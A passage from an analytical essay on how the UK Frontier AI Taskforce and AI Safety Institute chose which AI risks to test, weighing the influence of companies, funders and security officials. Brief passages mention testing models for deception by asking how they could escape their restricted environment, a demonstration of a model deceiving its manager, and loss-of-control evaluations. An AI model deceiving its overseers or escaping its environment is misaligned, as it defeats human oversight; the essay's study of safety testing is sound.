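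Access to the models came first, because everything else depended on it. Tests for misuse and alignment came next. Clark wanted the misuse tests to cover dangers that a government could judge better than a company, for example by checking a model's answers against classified information. For alignment, he suggested testing for deception by asking a model how it could escape the restricted computer environment it runs in and checking whether it hides what it knows.

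Clark put tests of societal impacts, including bias, one level lower. He called the subject "incredibly important" but doubted that the Taskforce had any special advantage over the universities, think tanks and companies already working on it. He proposed gathering existing tests into a single set, finding out which ones worked, and seeing whether policymakers could turn any into standards.

The tests the British team presented at Bletchley and described in February 2024 closely resemble this ranking. The team worked on misuse with security specialists, showed a model deceiving its manager, and ran only two tests for bias. A suspicious reader might conclude that an AI company had written the government's agenda. Clark's ideas could have reached the department through Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. He thanked her for her comments,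 and that summer she was informally advising the department's policy teams.

But showing that the ideas could have spread this way does not show that they did. Sunak had turned to safety before Clark wrote, and anyone who thought the state should do what others could not might have reached the same ranking, whether or not they worked for an AI company. The government also did not follow Clark's advice on bias, since AISI never published the combined set of tests he proposed. Clark himself warned that companies would lobby the Taskforce to capture it.

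The companies' control over access is better evidence of their influence than Clark's essay is. It let them veto parts of the agenda, but the documents do not show them using that veto to steer the Taskforce away from bias and towards biology.

### The September announcement and the October papers

The Frontier AI Taskforce announced its new name and its first partners together on 7 September, so we can't tell from the date which choice came first. When Hogarth explained the name, he mentioned cybersecurity and biosecurity but not autonomy, yet the first partner on his list was ARC Evals.

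Hogarth also said he had put security officials on the advisory board because several frontier risks "touch areas of national security". Three of its seven members held security posts. In October the government published a report on the risks of generative AI up to 2025, which drew partly on intelligence assessments, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*. The agencies were therefore contributing to the government's view of the risks. But Trail of Bits had been working on cyber capabilities since July, and the report's publication date does not show whether officials had seen the assessments by then.

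The summit's main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, covered a wider range of risks. Its contents list shows about three pages on societal harms, including a section on bias and fairness, and about three on misuse, followed by loss of control. The eight outside reviewers the government thanked included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who also advised the Taskforce. But they included Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, and Irene Solaiman, who studies AI's effects on society, as well. The government stressed that the paper was not official policy, but the AI Safety Institute later presented the paper's three risk areas as the background to its own agenda.

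Ministers chose a narrower focus for the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* acknowledged misinformation, bias and job losses as risks but left them to existing international talks and national policies, which in Britain meant the work set out in the March white paper. The remaining subjects were misuse and loss of control, as the Gradient Institute's *AI Safety Summit Policy Recommendations* noted.

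Hogarth's team went beyond that focus when it demonstrated biased pictures and biased career advice at the summit. At least on bias, its programme was broader than the ministers' agenda, the opposite of what we would expect if evaluators with narrow concerns had pulled a government with broader ones towards catastrophic risks.

### What the press investigations documented

In October 2023 The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published an investigation into the Taskforce's advisers and researchers. A version appeared in Byline Times as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, which pointed readers to a Politico story about the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" on Sunak's agenda.

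The investigation documented several connections:

- Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism, when it gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. He worked for OpenAI at the time and lived with Open Philanthropy's executive director, who later advised the Alignment Research Center.
- Krueger had received five grants from funders linked to effective altruism, worth $2.34 million in total.
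- Clifford's investment company had raised money from two co-founders of DeepMind.
- Bengio's research institute had received about $10 million from Google since 2016.

These are good reasons to ask for public declarations of interest. The AI Safety Institute later argued that independent testers have more legitimacy because they lack such conflicts, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". Byline Times asked the department how its conflict-of-interest rules worked in practice and got no answer.

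The Citizens claimed that the advisers' backgrounds make "clear" why distant existential risks were on the summit's agenda. The published evidence does not establish that, because it contains no minutes, emails or witness accounts showing that any of these people persuaded ministers to test for one risk instead of another. Byline Times wrote more cautiously that the backgrounds suggested the group "may" make decisions that sidelined the public. A government spokesperson disputed that effective altruism had influenced AI policy, though a denial is not strong evidence either.

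The evaluators' funding is a poor guide to whether they influenced the choice of risks, because most of the explanations predict the same funding. Suppose 80 of the 100 people who knew how to test for loss of control had received money from effective altruists. If a minister chose that risk independently and then hired five of the 100 at random, an average of four would have such funding. An observer would see the same connections if those five had persuaded the minister to choose that risk.

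The connections do not match the choice of risks very well, either. Press reports that September also traced the Collective Intelligence Project's early funding to the foundation of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor, yet the group's job was to develop social evaluations. The money behind Clifford's company and Bengio's institute came from Google and DeepMind's founders, so it is evidence of ties to companies, not to effective altruism. Neither The Citizens nor Byline Times examined the three security officials on the board, whose jobs gave them an obvious interest in weapons and cyber-attacks.

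The investigations are more useful for understanding how people came to advise on the tests. They show that several advisers knew one another or shared funders, which makes them less likely to have challenged one another's assumptions.

### AISI's statement about its own scope

The strongest direct evidence that the supply of testers mattered comes from the AI Safety Institute, which said in February 2024 that it began with "significant and plausible" risks for which it had in-house capability or could "partner with those that have it". The institute thus named availability as one of its criteria, whereas most of the evidence for the other explanations requires an inference from dates or personal connections. It also had little reason to invent this criterion, since a government institute would look better claiming to have chosen risks purely by how dangerous they were.

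AISI also said it was surveying other risks and would eventually build the capacity to work on them. It had apparently left at least some subjects off its first list because it was short of people or methods, though it did not say which subjects.

The statement does not show that the availability of skills came before the choice of risks. AISI published it five months after the Taskforce announced its first partners, so it describes skills that the government had already spent months assembling. It could be true even if the government had chosen the risks first and then recruited people who could test for them.

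It is also hard to tell from the final list which condition excluded a risk. Suppose officials consider ten risks. Six seem significant and plausible, testers are available for five, and only three meet both conditions. Someone who sees just those three cannot tell why the other seven are missing. The informative cases are the risks that clearly met only one condition.

Cyber-attacks come close to being a case where the choice of risk selected the evaluator, because the Taskforce paid for tests that did not yet exist. But it could do so only because a suitable company existed, so the supply of evaluators still limited which risks it could test. That limit was loosening by February 2024, when AISI had 22 partner organisations, twice as many as the government had named before the summit.

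In the same paper, AISI said it had set its priorities through "engagement across industry and academia" and would concentrate on areas where it could add the most value. This gives some support to the view that companies had a say. AISI did not mention civil society in that sentence, although elsewhere it listed civil society among the groups with which it would share information.

### Four risks with different histories

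For biology, the best-supported explanation is that the government chose the risk and then found people to test for it. Officials had named biosecurity in March. Hogarth had mentioned biochemical weapons in his April article, and he cited biology again in September, a month before the Taskforce announced Gryphon Scientific as a partner. AISI's own staff ran the microbiology questions. Security agencies may well have encouraged the focus on biology, since they worried about biological attacks long before language models existed. The borrowed evaluators probably influenced how the government tested for biological risks more than whether it did.

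The cyber tests also look like a deliberate choice, because the department specified the subject in a contract that began on 24 July. The documents do not show who made that choice. It could have been Hogarth, security officials, or both. Hogarth had warned in April that AI that writes software could help to develop cyber weapons. The evaluators are less likely to have persuaded the government to run these tests. Trail of Bits was a commercial firm, and Khlaaf, who led its work, later criticised this kind of testing.

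The evaluators' own priorities mattered most for autonomy. Ministers had talked about existential threats in May, and ARC Evals had turned that untestable worry into tasks that an agent either completes or does not. Without groups like ARC Evals, Apollo and Redwood, a government worried about losing control of AI could still have commissioned a paper on the subject, like the one GO-Science was already preparing, but it would have struggled to demonstrate anything at Bletchley. The evaluators' priorities are almost impossible to separate from their availability here, because nearly everyone who could run such tests had learned to do so out of concern about that risk.

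Even so, the evaluators did not create the demand for safety research. Sunak had already committed the government to it when Hogarth, who shared many of the evaluators' concerns, invited them to join. Their influence was greatest after those two decisions and before the tests were finished, when somebody had to decide what "loss of control" would mean in practice.

Bias testing had a different history. Availability helps explain why the team tested for bias at all, since the image study was easy to repeat and specialists in social harms had joined, but it cannot easily explain why the work faded. AISI had designed the career test itself, and still had a research director and technical staff for societal impacts after Rumman Chowdhury left. The subject may have lost an advocate when she left, which would fit the view that specialists bring their priorities with them and take them when they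 go. Ministers had also made other bodies responsible for bias from the start, in the March white paper and again before the summit, so nobody at AISI had to answer for dropping it.
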